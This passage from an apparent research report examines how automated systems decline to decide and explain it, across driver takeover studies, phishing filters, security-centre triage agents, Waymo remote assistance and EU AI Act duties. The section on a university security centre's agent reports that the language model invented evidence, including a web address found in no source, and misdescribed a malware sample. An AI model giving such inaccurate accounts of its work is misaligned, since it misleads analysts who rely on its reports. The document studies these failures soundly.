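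People who saw the text took over faster and kept a longer time to collision, and some of them acted before the request. But they held their lane less steadily and rated the car as less useful. Huang and colleagues suggest that the text seemed redundant next to the light and that greater awareness of the risk made steering harder.

The statistics probably overstate how certain these differences are. The reported tests assume more independent observations than there were participants, even for a questionnaire that each person filled in once after the drives. If the analysis treated several values from one person as coming from different people, it would have understated how easily chance could produce such differences.

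None of these experiments compared naming the hazard with naming a limit under the same conditions. Both kinds of reason were associated with faster takeovers, and the complaints about usefulness came from an experiment in which the car already had a warning light. The case for naming the hazard is mostly practical, because it gives the driver something to look for. Naming a limit could help the driver anticipate later requests in similar conditions, but "visibility too low" doesn't indicate where to look.

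A car that has rejected an input often can't name the hazard because it hasn't identified the object. If it can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post, it has no basis for the message "Pedestrian ahead", but "Unclear object, right" would be accurate and still direct the driver's eyes. The closest message in these experiments was "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", from the drive where the car asked for permission. Participants rated that car as less intelligent than the one that gave an explanation and then acted. A message that expresses doubt may therefore lower people's opinion of a car even when the doubt is justified.

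### Showing uncertainty all the time

A car could also display its uncertainty throughout the drive, so that a takeover request is less surprising. *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) describes several such designs. Beller and colleagues used an icon of a confused face with open palms. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars that filled up as the car became more confident, like a phone's signal display. Kunze and colleagues showed a heartbeat that quickened from 50 to 140 beats a minute as reliability fell.

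These displays generally led to faster takeovers or safer driving, but papers describe their effect on trust differently. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that the face raised trust and the bars lowered it. Du and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence of more trust, while Krüger and colleagues describe the trust in both as better matched to the system. Krüger and colleagues' description is the most useful because Helldin and colleagues varied the weather. Drivers should trust a car less when bad weather makes it unreliable, so a display that raised trust in all weathers would be dangerous.

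A visual display also draws attention away from the road, and drivers watching a video may not look at it. Kunze and colleagues later combined a display for peripheral vision with vibration when uncertainty was highest. With this combination, drivers had a lower workload and took over better than with a display they had to look at directly.

Most of these designs show how uncertain the car is but not what it is uncertain about, so they are closer to a certainty score than to an explanation. Krüger and colleagues tried to convey the source of the uncertainty with a belt that vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching. When the sensors could not tell which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration moved back and forth across the possible directions. Fourteen people tested the belt in a simulator and could understand the signal. The belt has not been tested on people who were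 not watching the road before they had to take over, because it assisted people who were already driving.

### Scripted reasons and real doubt

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance when the car would be uncertain and why. Huang and colleagues' light turned red because the script included dense fog. A real certainty score might also fall because of a shadow or a plastic bag that the driver can see is harmless. If "Unclear object, right" usually meant a plastic bag, drivers might stop looking. Participants received only a few requests in about an hour, too few to show how they would respond after months of false alarms.

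The reasons were also true. A wrong reason could do more harm than a plain beep, for example by making the driver look right when the danger is on the left. The risk will grow if language models write the messages. *Driver Assistant* (2025) uses a language model to persuade distracted drivers to change what they are doing, and compares it with conventional spoken alerts. Such a system can adapt its words to the driver, but a fluent explanation of the road ahead would still need checking against the sensor data, and a 7-second budget leaves little time for that.

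Most participants were in their twenties, and none risked a real crash. In a real car, fear of a collision might make a driver respond faster to a takeover request or ignore the explanation completely.

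## Field studies of security staff and undecided email

If the invented filter can't decide about the parcel notice, a company can deliver it with a warning banner or quarantine it, holding it where the recipient can't open it. According to *Phishing in Organizations*, Gmail and other popular services use such banners, and filters often let doubtful mail through to avoid blocking too much good mail.

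A recipient who distrusts the notice can report it, usually with a button in the mail program. Slower software may then check it again, and an analyst may examine it. The analyst either clears the notice or removes it, along with any copies in other mailboxes. The verdict can then become a training label for the filter.

People at different points on this path see different reasons:

| Person | What they see |
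|---|---|
| Recipient | A banner with a general warning, or a list of features such as a link whose real target differs from the one on display |
| Employee who reported the mail | Whether the mail was malicious, if the company sends feedback |
| Analyst using Microsoft's triage agent | A verdict, the main evidence for it and a diagram of the steps that led to it |
| Administrator who submits a mail to Microsoft | A result such as "No threats found", with an explanation written by AI |

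All of these describe suspicious features or explain a verdict, but none explains why the filter could not decide. For example, a detailed banner on the parcel notice might mention the link mismatch, but the recipient wouldn't learn that the mismatch was too small to block the message and too large to deliver it normally. The person who supplies a label may not learn what happens to it either. In a notice about submitted mail, Microsoft says only that "Filters may be updated" after a result of "No threats found" or "Threats found".

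### Employees who report suspicious mail

*Phishing in Organizations* describes a trial that ran from July 2019 to October 2020 at a company with more than 56,000 employees, in businesses including logistics, finance and transport. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees and gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious email. Employees also reported 7,191 real messages. About 49% of these were harmless and 33% were spam or unwanted newsletters. The other 18% were presumably phishing or other threats.

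An automated system checked every report first. It had stricter settings than the company's main filter and more time, so it could follow links. Staff decided only 689 of the 7,191 reports, about 1.5 a day, which is a very light workload for a company of that size. They overturned the system's verdict on 50 of those. But the study can't show how many of the other 6,502 the system got wrong. An error rate of 1% would mean 65 mistakes, more than the staff corrected.

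About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of the email's delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 of them would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The five-minute estimate is optimistic if only eight employees report. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving that fast, the chance of at least one is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

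However, employees reported only about 9% of the simulated phishing messages. The rate ranged from 22% among people who used computers for varied office work to under 8% among those who mostly used one specialised program. An owner who treated unreported mail as legitimate would therefore train the filter with many wrong labels. If the parcel notice is phishing and nobody reports it, the filter could learn to deliver the next one with confidence.

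Employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more emails than those who heard only about their mistakes. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers formed the groups. The positive-feedback group included only people who had reported at least one malicious email, and people who report a lot are more likely to have done so.

One correct verdict can apply to many messages. In the last five months of the trial, the company searched for mail similar to what employees had reported and found 252 phishing campaigns with 28,830 messages, an average of 114 each. A company could also group similar undecided mail before review, so that an analyst examines one parcel notice instead of a hundred similar ones.

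The trial provides little evidence about undecided mail. Its results don't separate reported mail that the filter was uncertain about from reported mail that it had delivered with confidence. The company also put the trial's banners only on simulated phishing, not on real mail that its filter found suspicious.

### How many hours review takes

A company that receives 100,000 emails a day and leaves 1% undecided has 1,000 to review. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day. If an analyst can spend six hours a day on review, the company needs more than eight analysts for this task.

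Three minutes may be too low. In Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), Microsoft puts the time at up to 30 minutes for an analyst to establish that a reported mail is harmless. The workload falls sharply if software can settle nine cases in ten first, roughly as it did in the reporting trial:

| Minutes per mail | Analysts review all 1,000 | Analysts review 100 |
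|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 hours | 5 hours |
| 10 | 167 hours | 17 hours |
| 30 | 500 hours | 50 hours |

Undecided mail might be harder for the software than reported mail, though, because much of what employees report is obviously harmless or ordinary spam.

The owner can also start from the number of analysts. Two analysts with six hours each can review 240 mails a day at three minutes per mail, so the filter can leave only 0.24% undecided. Any more than that creates a backlog. A company with eight analysts and 1,000 undecided mails a day, for example, would fall behind by 40 mails daily. A parcel notice that waits a week for review is of little use to the recipient.

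Explanations take time to read, but they could save time overall if they shortened the rest of the review, for example by directing the analyst to the sender's address instead of the email's wording.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes how analysts cope with a constant stream of mostly unimportant alerts. They suppress whole categories, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools provide. An overloaded analyst might well read the explanation of why the filter left an email undecided instead of reading the email.

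### Quarantine for doubtful software

The same limit on analysts' time applies to malware detection. *Transcending Transcend* describes how malware authors keep changing their programs to avoid detection, so new samples look less and less like the training data and the classifier makes more mistakes. Transcend and its successor, Transcendent, use conformal prediction to find samples the classifier is likely to get wrong, then quarantine them until an expert can examine them.

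The number of rejections can therefore rise just when attackers are most active. Suppose a company checks 20,000 files a day and rejects those with credibility below 0.1. As long as new files resemble the calibration files, it should reject at most about 2,000 a day. If changes in malware raise the share of rejected files to 25%, the company has 5,000 rejections a day and the same number of analysts.

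The owner could lower the threshold and accept more wrong verdicts, or let the queue grow. A better long-term solution is to retrain the classifier on the analysts' verdicts, as in the CADE tests, so that it rejects fewer similar files later. Explanations could help if they showed that hundreds of quarantined files were unfamiliar for the same reason, because an analyst could then examine only a few of them.

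Quarantine works best for files that aren't urgent. An app store can hold a suspicious app for several days with little harm, but holding a parcel delivery email that long would have much the same effect as blocking it.

### What analysts want to know about an alarm

An alarm from a security tool is a warning rather than a rejection, but it leaves the analyst with a similar task. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. They also interviewed 21 people at seven centres, five of them in the UK. Only two of the survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the complaints in the study mainly concern tools with fixed rules.

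The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of how many alarms are false. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most false alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects what it was designed to, but the cause is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The analyst needs to know something about the business to settle a benign trigger, as with an ambiguous email.

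Several analysts complained that their tools gave no reason for an alarm, or only a generic sentence. One incident responder had lost respect for such alarms. A lead analyst wanted to see the exact content that a rule had matched and a little of what followed it, because analysts could not confirm an attack otherwise. For the parcel notice, the equivalent would be the link's full address rather than a message that the link is suspicious.

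Other facts were missing from the tools, so no explanation of an alarm could have included them. One team investigated heavy traffic from its customer to another company, then discovered that the customer had just bought that company.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about language models between January 2025 and April 2026. Many wanted a model to provide both its reasoning and its sources so that they could check its assessment. Others doubted that this would protect them. One said that citations are not always reliable, and another that a model can present sound reasoning for a wrong answer.

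Practitioners feared over-reliance more than invented facts, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager described how people repeatedly skip reviews because the tool has been working well, until the model is making the decisions and nobody has noticed the change. A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to humans. This is reasonable when a missed attack would be very harmful, but it also gives staff more mail to review, which makes them more likely to skip checks.

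Interviews can show what analysts find frustrating, but not whether explanations would improve their decisions. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a field study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of an explanation tool, and the tool did not make them more accurate. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) recommends counterfactuals and other detailed explanations for experienced analysts, but its evidence comes from simulated tasks with fairly few participants.

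### Analysts' own reasons

An analyst who labels an email the filter left undecided could also give the filter a reason for the label. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how good such reasons are. Twelve analysts at one security operations centre (SOC) in German-speaking Europe had 30 minutes to judge six alarms from their own systems and write down why each was true or false.

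The analysts were right in 60 of 72 cases but gave a valid reason in only 22 of those 60. The 60 is less impressive than it looks because four of the six alarms were false, so calling every alarm false would have been right two-thirds of the time. Results varied a lot between alarms. For a scheduled security scan, all 12 analysts were right and eight gave a valid reason. For traffic that a firewall rule specifically allowed for software developers, 11 were right but only one gave a valid reason.

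Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition or could not put their reasoning into words. The limit of about five minutes per alarm may also have shortened their answers, and the marking was strict. For example, "everything is normal" did not count as a valid reason for calling an alarm false.

Analysts often said information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment database. A link to the right record may therefore help someone reviewing an undecided email more than another paragraph of explanation. The results also suggest that a filter's owner should trust analysts' labels more than their reasons, especially if the reasons will become rules for future mail.

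### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft sells a system that does learn from analysts' written reasons. Its Phishing Triage Agent, which Microsoft (2025) has released for general use, uses a language model to examine email that employees report. Microsoft's documentation describes two possible verdicts. The agent closes the case if it classifies the report as a false alarm, and leaves the case open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious. It writes an explanation in both cases.

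An analyst who disagrees with the agent's verdict can change it and explain why in ordinary language. If the analyst approves, the agent stores the explanation as a "lesson" and applies it to similar mail. Microsoft recommends firm, specific feedback, such as a rule that file-sharing mail should come only from one named provider. Its examples of feedback that may fail include a comment that contractor emails look different from usual, "so they might be phishing". The analyst must also choose between "phishing" and "not malicious", and so has no obvious way to teach the agent that certain mail is ambiguous and should always go to a person.

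The documentation doesn't describe an undecided verdict. Another Microsoft page lists a step in which the agent escalates or resolves a case "based on severity and confidence", so low confidence may send some mail to an analyst. But if the agent labels that mail as phishing, the analyst will read reasons for that verdict rather than an explanation of why the case was doubtful. For the parcel notice, those reasons could have the same anchoring effect as the filter's prediction.

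According to Microsoft's figures, 90% of the emails that employees report as phishing are harmless. Petri's *Microsoft Security Copilot Expands with Phishing Triage Agent for Faster Incident Response* adds that the agent resolves 90% of these false alarms automatically. At these rates, 900 of 1,000 reported emails would be harmless, and the agent would close 810 of them. At up to 30 minutes each, this could save up to 405 hours.

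These figures don't include how many real phishing emails the agent closes by mistake. If it wrongly closed five of the 100, they would be among 815 closed cases, each with a fluent explanation of why the email was harmless. Analysts have little reason to open those cases, so a company would need to check a random sample to estimate the error rate. Microsoft's documentation mentions controlled evaluations in which the agent improved accuracy and efficiency, but gives no numbers.

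There is little evidence from other users. In an interview, one analyst told Thurner and colleagues that the analyst's centre had built a tool with a language model and run it on more than 300 emails that had got past the spam filter. The analyst was "pleasantly surprised" by its skill. Practitioners had also seen phishing-detection models treat broken English or foreign-language text as a sign of an attack.

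### An agent that can answer "uncertain"

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built a language-model agent for the security centre of a large university. The agent looks up information about an alert in several systems and drafts a report that calls the alert benign, malicious or uncertain. Two of the researchers worked at the centre as analysts for about 14 months. Six other analysts then used the agent on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. These alerts concerned network traffic, not email, but the "uncertain" verdicts are close to rejections with a written reason.

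| Agent's verdict | Alerts | Analyst removed the recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 |

Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain alerts as benign, left 12 uncertain and judged two malicious. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same detection rule, which flags tunnels, connections that make a private computer reachable from the internet. Both attackers and students use tunnels. The analysts knew how common student use was at their university, but the agent lacked this information, so its doubt was reasonable. A useful explanation would have stated that the agent lacked data on how often tunnels at this university are harmless.

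In 26 cases, analysts deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. This makes the report easier to read, but someone who later trained a classifier on the filed reports would see an ordinary benign alert, with no sign that the agent had been unsure or that local knowledge had settled the case. The centre could avoid this by storing the agent's original verdict separately.

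Analysts used the agent much more once they could check its evidence. They used it on only three alerts in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted, and analysts used it on 105 more alerts. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of their reports on those alerts. Other changes in the same period may have contributed, including a new report layout and instructions that analysts wrote for the agent. Still, the screenshots had a clear advantage over text because the model could write false sentences but could not create images.

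The model invented evidence at least once. In a report on a tunnel alert, it flagged as suspicious a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished the address from real evidence, and the analyst found the error only by asking where the address came from. In another case, the agent found a malware sample mentioned in an alert's reference material and described it as if it were on the user's computer. An automatic check that every address in a draft appears in the source data would have caught the first mistake but not the second, in which the sample was real and only its connection to the computer was false.

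The three analysts who made the most use of the agent estimated that it saved them time. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without it. The study doesn't establish how accurate the agent was, because analysts chose which alerts to give it and had read its report before they decided. If a persuasive draft led an analyst to close a real attack as benign, the case would appear in the records as agreement.

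## Operating records of driverless cars that ask for help

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so when its software is unsure, it can send a question to remote assistance staff. Records of these questions are the nearest thing to field evidence of driving software declining to decide, but a request doesn't always mean that the software declined. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars may ask for context even when they could confidently proceed. Some requests, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean, have nothing to do with driving.

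Much of the public information about the process comes from letters that Aurora (2026) and six other companies sent to US Senator Edward J. Markey, who had asked what their remote staff do and how often.

### From question to answer

According to Waymo's letter, a request goes through these steps:

1. The car sends a request, and the system assigns it to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
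2. The agent looks at the situation and answers the question or suggests a path.
3. The car's software decides whether to use the answer.
4. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

The car controls its own movement throughout and keeps working on the question while it waits for an agent to answer. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an answer arrives. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time.

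Companies show their staff different information. At Motional, the car usually stops or slows to a crawl, then sends its view of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Motional's agents can use the outside cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's system detects, and can also see its planned next move.

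A proposed plan saves time, but a wrong one may mislead staff, as the model's wrong predictions did in the wildlife experiment. None of the letters reports how often staff approve a bad plan.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from the Philippines (medians) |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
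| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |

Some of these delays come from later correspondence published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. *Remote Back Seat Operators* treats the wide range of delays as a safety risk but notes that no research has found the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. When a car has stopped and is waiting for a person to think, a tenth of a second matters little compared with the number of people available. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines,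 for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. This ratio of roughly one agent for every 43 cars is enough only if few cars need an answer at once.

If no answer comes, the car needs a safe fallback. Aurora's trucks would pull off the motorway, and Motional's cars are designed to come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose contact with staff. But a car that is still connected and in a queue for an answer may wait where it is, as happened in San Francisco.

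### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all traffic stops and takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car asked staff to confirm that it could go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

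Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

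A queue like this can grow quickly even if staff are only slightly short of capacity. Suppose they can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait three minutes. (A real queue would grow more slowly, since a waiting car doesn't ask again, and some cars would settle the question themselves.)

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the other cars. Some of the stops came from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no stop that long.

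The average was therefore good, but the failures were serious. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that her staff had called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. She also said trouble with the cars started almost immediately, while Waymo says it began at about 5 pm.

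Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right on the available evidence. Each car did what its designers intended, but nobody had matched the rule for when to ask for help to the number of people who could answer.

### Many rejections with one cause

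A threshold that works well for each car can fail for a fleet. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and each has a 1% chance of waiting for an answer at any given moment. If the cars' difficulties are unrelated, an average of eight will be waiting, and the chance that more than 20 are waiting is less than 1 in 10,000, so an owner could reasonably plan for 20. But if a power cut raises every car's chance to 20%, about 160 will be waiting, and an owner who assumed the difficulties were unrelated would not have planned for this.

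In a power cut, each car already waiting for help lengthens the wait for the next one, until asking is no longer worthwhile. A car should then decide for itself more often, or else pull over before it reaches the junction, but it needs information about the queue to do either at the right time.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This would be hard for an agent who receives one car's request at a time.

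The reason for each request was probably clear, since an agent who reads that a traffic signal is dark can see why the car needs help. But even with a hundred correct explanations like this, someone has to count the requests by type and place to find the more useful explanation, that the power is out across the district.

Waymo has made two changes to how it handles requests about dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in these requests now sets off an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the city's hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact staff at dark lights, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

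Waymo hasn't published how the mark changes a car's calculation, but an invented example shows why it could help. Suppose a car's cameras read 99% of dead signals as dark, but also misread 0.1% of working signals as dark because of glare or a blocked view.

| Share of signals that are dead | Chance that a signal is dead if it looks dark |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (ordinary day) | 50% |
| 1 in 2 (blackout) | 99.9% |

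An image that is highly ambiguous on an ordinary day has an almost certain interpretation during a blackout. The mark settles the shared part of the question for all cars at once, so each car only has to check whether its own junction is clear.

The mark creates a new risk if it stays in place after the power returns, because a car that misreads a working red light as dark may cross it with confidence. The mark also helps only with power cuts, while a flood or an earthquake could confuse many cars at once in ways nobody has prepared a mark for. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. The alert would probably be more useful than the mark in a flood or an earthquake, as long as it also counts requests that aren't about traffic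 lights.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Staff can also answer promptly and be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on one case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

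The question explained the car's doubt briefly and specifically. It identified both the object and the feature that mattered, which most of the takeover messages in the simulator experiments did not. But it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An investigator can't tell from the "no" alone whether the agent took it for another kind of bus or missed the lights. The question also omitted what would follow from each answer. A wrong "yes" would have made the empty car wait briefly, while the wrong "no" sent it past children boarding a bus.

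The car could have allowed for this difference in its treatment of the answer. Suppose it had put the chance of active signals at 60%, and agents are right 95% of the time. After one "no", the chance is still 7.3%:

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.073

If passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting, the expected loss is 7.3 for passing and 1 for waiting, so the car should wait. A second, independent "no" would lower the chance that the signals are active to 0.4%, and the car could then go. But two agents looking at the same poor image aren't independent, so a second look from a better angle or a few seconds later might help more than a second agent.

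All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does, at least for advice of this kind. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But when it asks for help because its own reading is uncertain, it has much less to check the answer against. The road past the bus may well have been clear of obstacles, but driving along it was still illegal.

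The senator's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The concern about licences arose because Waymo has staff in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

### The same behaviour for a different reason

Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before, apparently without any answer from remote staff. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traces those cases to a software release that reached most cars in mid-September 2025. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then drove on because the software treated them as blocking it.

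The car was confident in that decision, so a reject option might never have caught the fault. From the pavement, both events would have looked the same, with a car stopping for a bus and then driving past it, but they had different causes and need different remedies. Better software for predicting what a bus will do doesn't help an agent who misreads a picture, and training agents better only helps if the car asks them.

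Waymo finished updating the 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and will also examine what caused the later incidents. Waymo's explanation may be correct for the earlier cases, but it evidently doesn't fully explain why its cars pass school buses.

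### Doubt that never became a warning

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle. The system had no good way to act on this uncertainty and did not warn the driver in time.

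The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty. A reject option could have slowed the car after several changes in a row, whatever the object was. An explanation such as "unclear object, left" might then have helped the driver, but drivers in the simulator experiments often needed several seconds to respond, so the car would have had to brake first. The Austin car handled this better because it stopped before asking for help.

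### What public records explain

Companies write most of the public records themselves, and each kind of record covers only certain events. A record of crashes would include neither of the two main cases above, because the Austin car hit nothing and a car that waits at a junction for ten minutes hasn't crashed. A company's crash report to the regulator includes a written account of what happened. Waymo and Zoox say that they let the regulator publish these accounts in full, and Zoox adds that its accounts would mention any part its remote staff had played.

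Disengagement reports can also omit requests for help. California has required companies that test automated cars to report each time the automated system disengaged, with a short description of the cause. The reports were designed for test cars with a human ready to drive. When remote staff answer a car's question, the system stays engaged, so a car could ask for help a hundred times a day and have no disengagements to report.

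The figure of 1,593 stops during the power cut comes from a newer measure, which counts stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. It leaves out a car that blocks a junction for 110 seconds. Waymo objects that it can't always tell whether help was necessary without an expert review of each stop, so the measure may also include stops where the car didn't need help. It records how long a car stood still but not why. It also counts stops rather than cars, so SFCTA was wrong to write that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Only 829 were in the area, and some of them stopped more than once.

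Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential. At a hearing in January, it said only that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later.

None of the seven companies told the senator how often its cars ask for help. Waymo argues that the number of requests isn't informative because its cars withdraw most of them. That is a fair objection, but the senator also asked what share of requests changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that as a trade secret. Its other figures give only a very loose upper limit on how often agents answer. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles. If an answer takes 30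 seconds, agents could give at most about one every three miles. The true rate could be much lower, such as one every 30 or 300 miles.

May Mobility's letter gives another reason for withholding such numbers: companies have no standard way to count them, so comparisons could mislead. This is true, since a company whose cars ask for help before every unusual manoeuvre would look worse than a less cautious one whose cars ask only after they have stopped. Withholding the numbers doesn't fix this problem, but a common definition would solve much of it.

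Motional is the only one of the seven to break down its remote interactions by reason. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Motional presents this as progress, and it may be, but the percentages don't measure how often the cars ask for help. If the cars made 100 requests a month in 2022, about ten were for other reasons. If those reasons still produce ten requests a month, the total has fallen to about 11. If the total is still 100, requests for other reasons have risen to about 94.

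### Reasons for the moment and reasons for later

A remote agent has seconds to respond and needs one clear question with a good view of the scene. A manager deciding whether to suspend the service has minutes and needs to know how many cars are sending the same request from the same place. A firefighter behind a stalled robotaxi needs to know whether it is about to move and, if not, how to move it, but not why it stopped. During the power cut, firefighters and dispatchers had to get this information by telephone, and the mayor called Waymo's chief executive himself, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

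Engineers and investigators can take much longer, and their explanations depend on comparing many events. The first school bus incident that Waymo attributes to the September software happened on 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents, and the recall report followed on 10 December, 11 weeks after the first incident. The car could not have reported this cause at the time because its software treated driving on as correct.

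A later explanation also depends on what the company kept. All seven companies say they record remote sessions in some form, and the law may require more. To learn why an agent answered "No", an investigator would want the question, the reply and the exact images on the agent's screen. After a session ends, May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to its agents, but it does record their screens during shifts. That recording may be sufficient if it is sharp enough to show whether a light was flashing.

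## What law and technical standards require

A recording of a remote agent's screen may help an investigator months later, but it explains nothing to a passenger in a stopped car. The law can oblige a company to keep the recording and leave it free to tell the passenger nothing. Four duties are easy to run together:

- notice: telling a person that the system has declined to decide
- reason: explaining why it declined in that case
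- documentation: describing in advance when it tends to decline
- record: keeping data that an investigator can examine later

A mail filter's owner could meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. A folder labelled "undecided" gives notice but no reason. A manual warning that the filter performs poorly on mail without links is documentation, but someone who receives the calendar invitation may never see the manual. An engineer could reconstruct the rejection of the parcel notice from a log of its features, its score of 0.2 and both cut-offs, even if the recipient never heard about the rejection.

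Legal texts establish which of these a company must provide, but they are not evidence that companies comply or that anyone benefits when they do.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Others are safety components of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system with a reject option is its deployer.

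*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, requires instructions for use that give the system's accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect it. This comes close to requiring providers to document when the system declines to decide, but Article 13 doesn't mention coverage, the share of cases that the system decides. Still, instructions that gave accuracy without coverage would hardly be "complete", as the article requires. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which the instructions should also cover "deployer action that may influence system behaviour", which would include moving the threshold at which the system declines.

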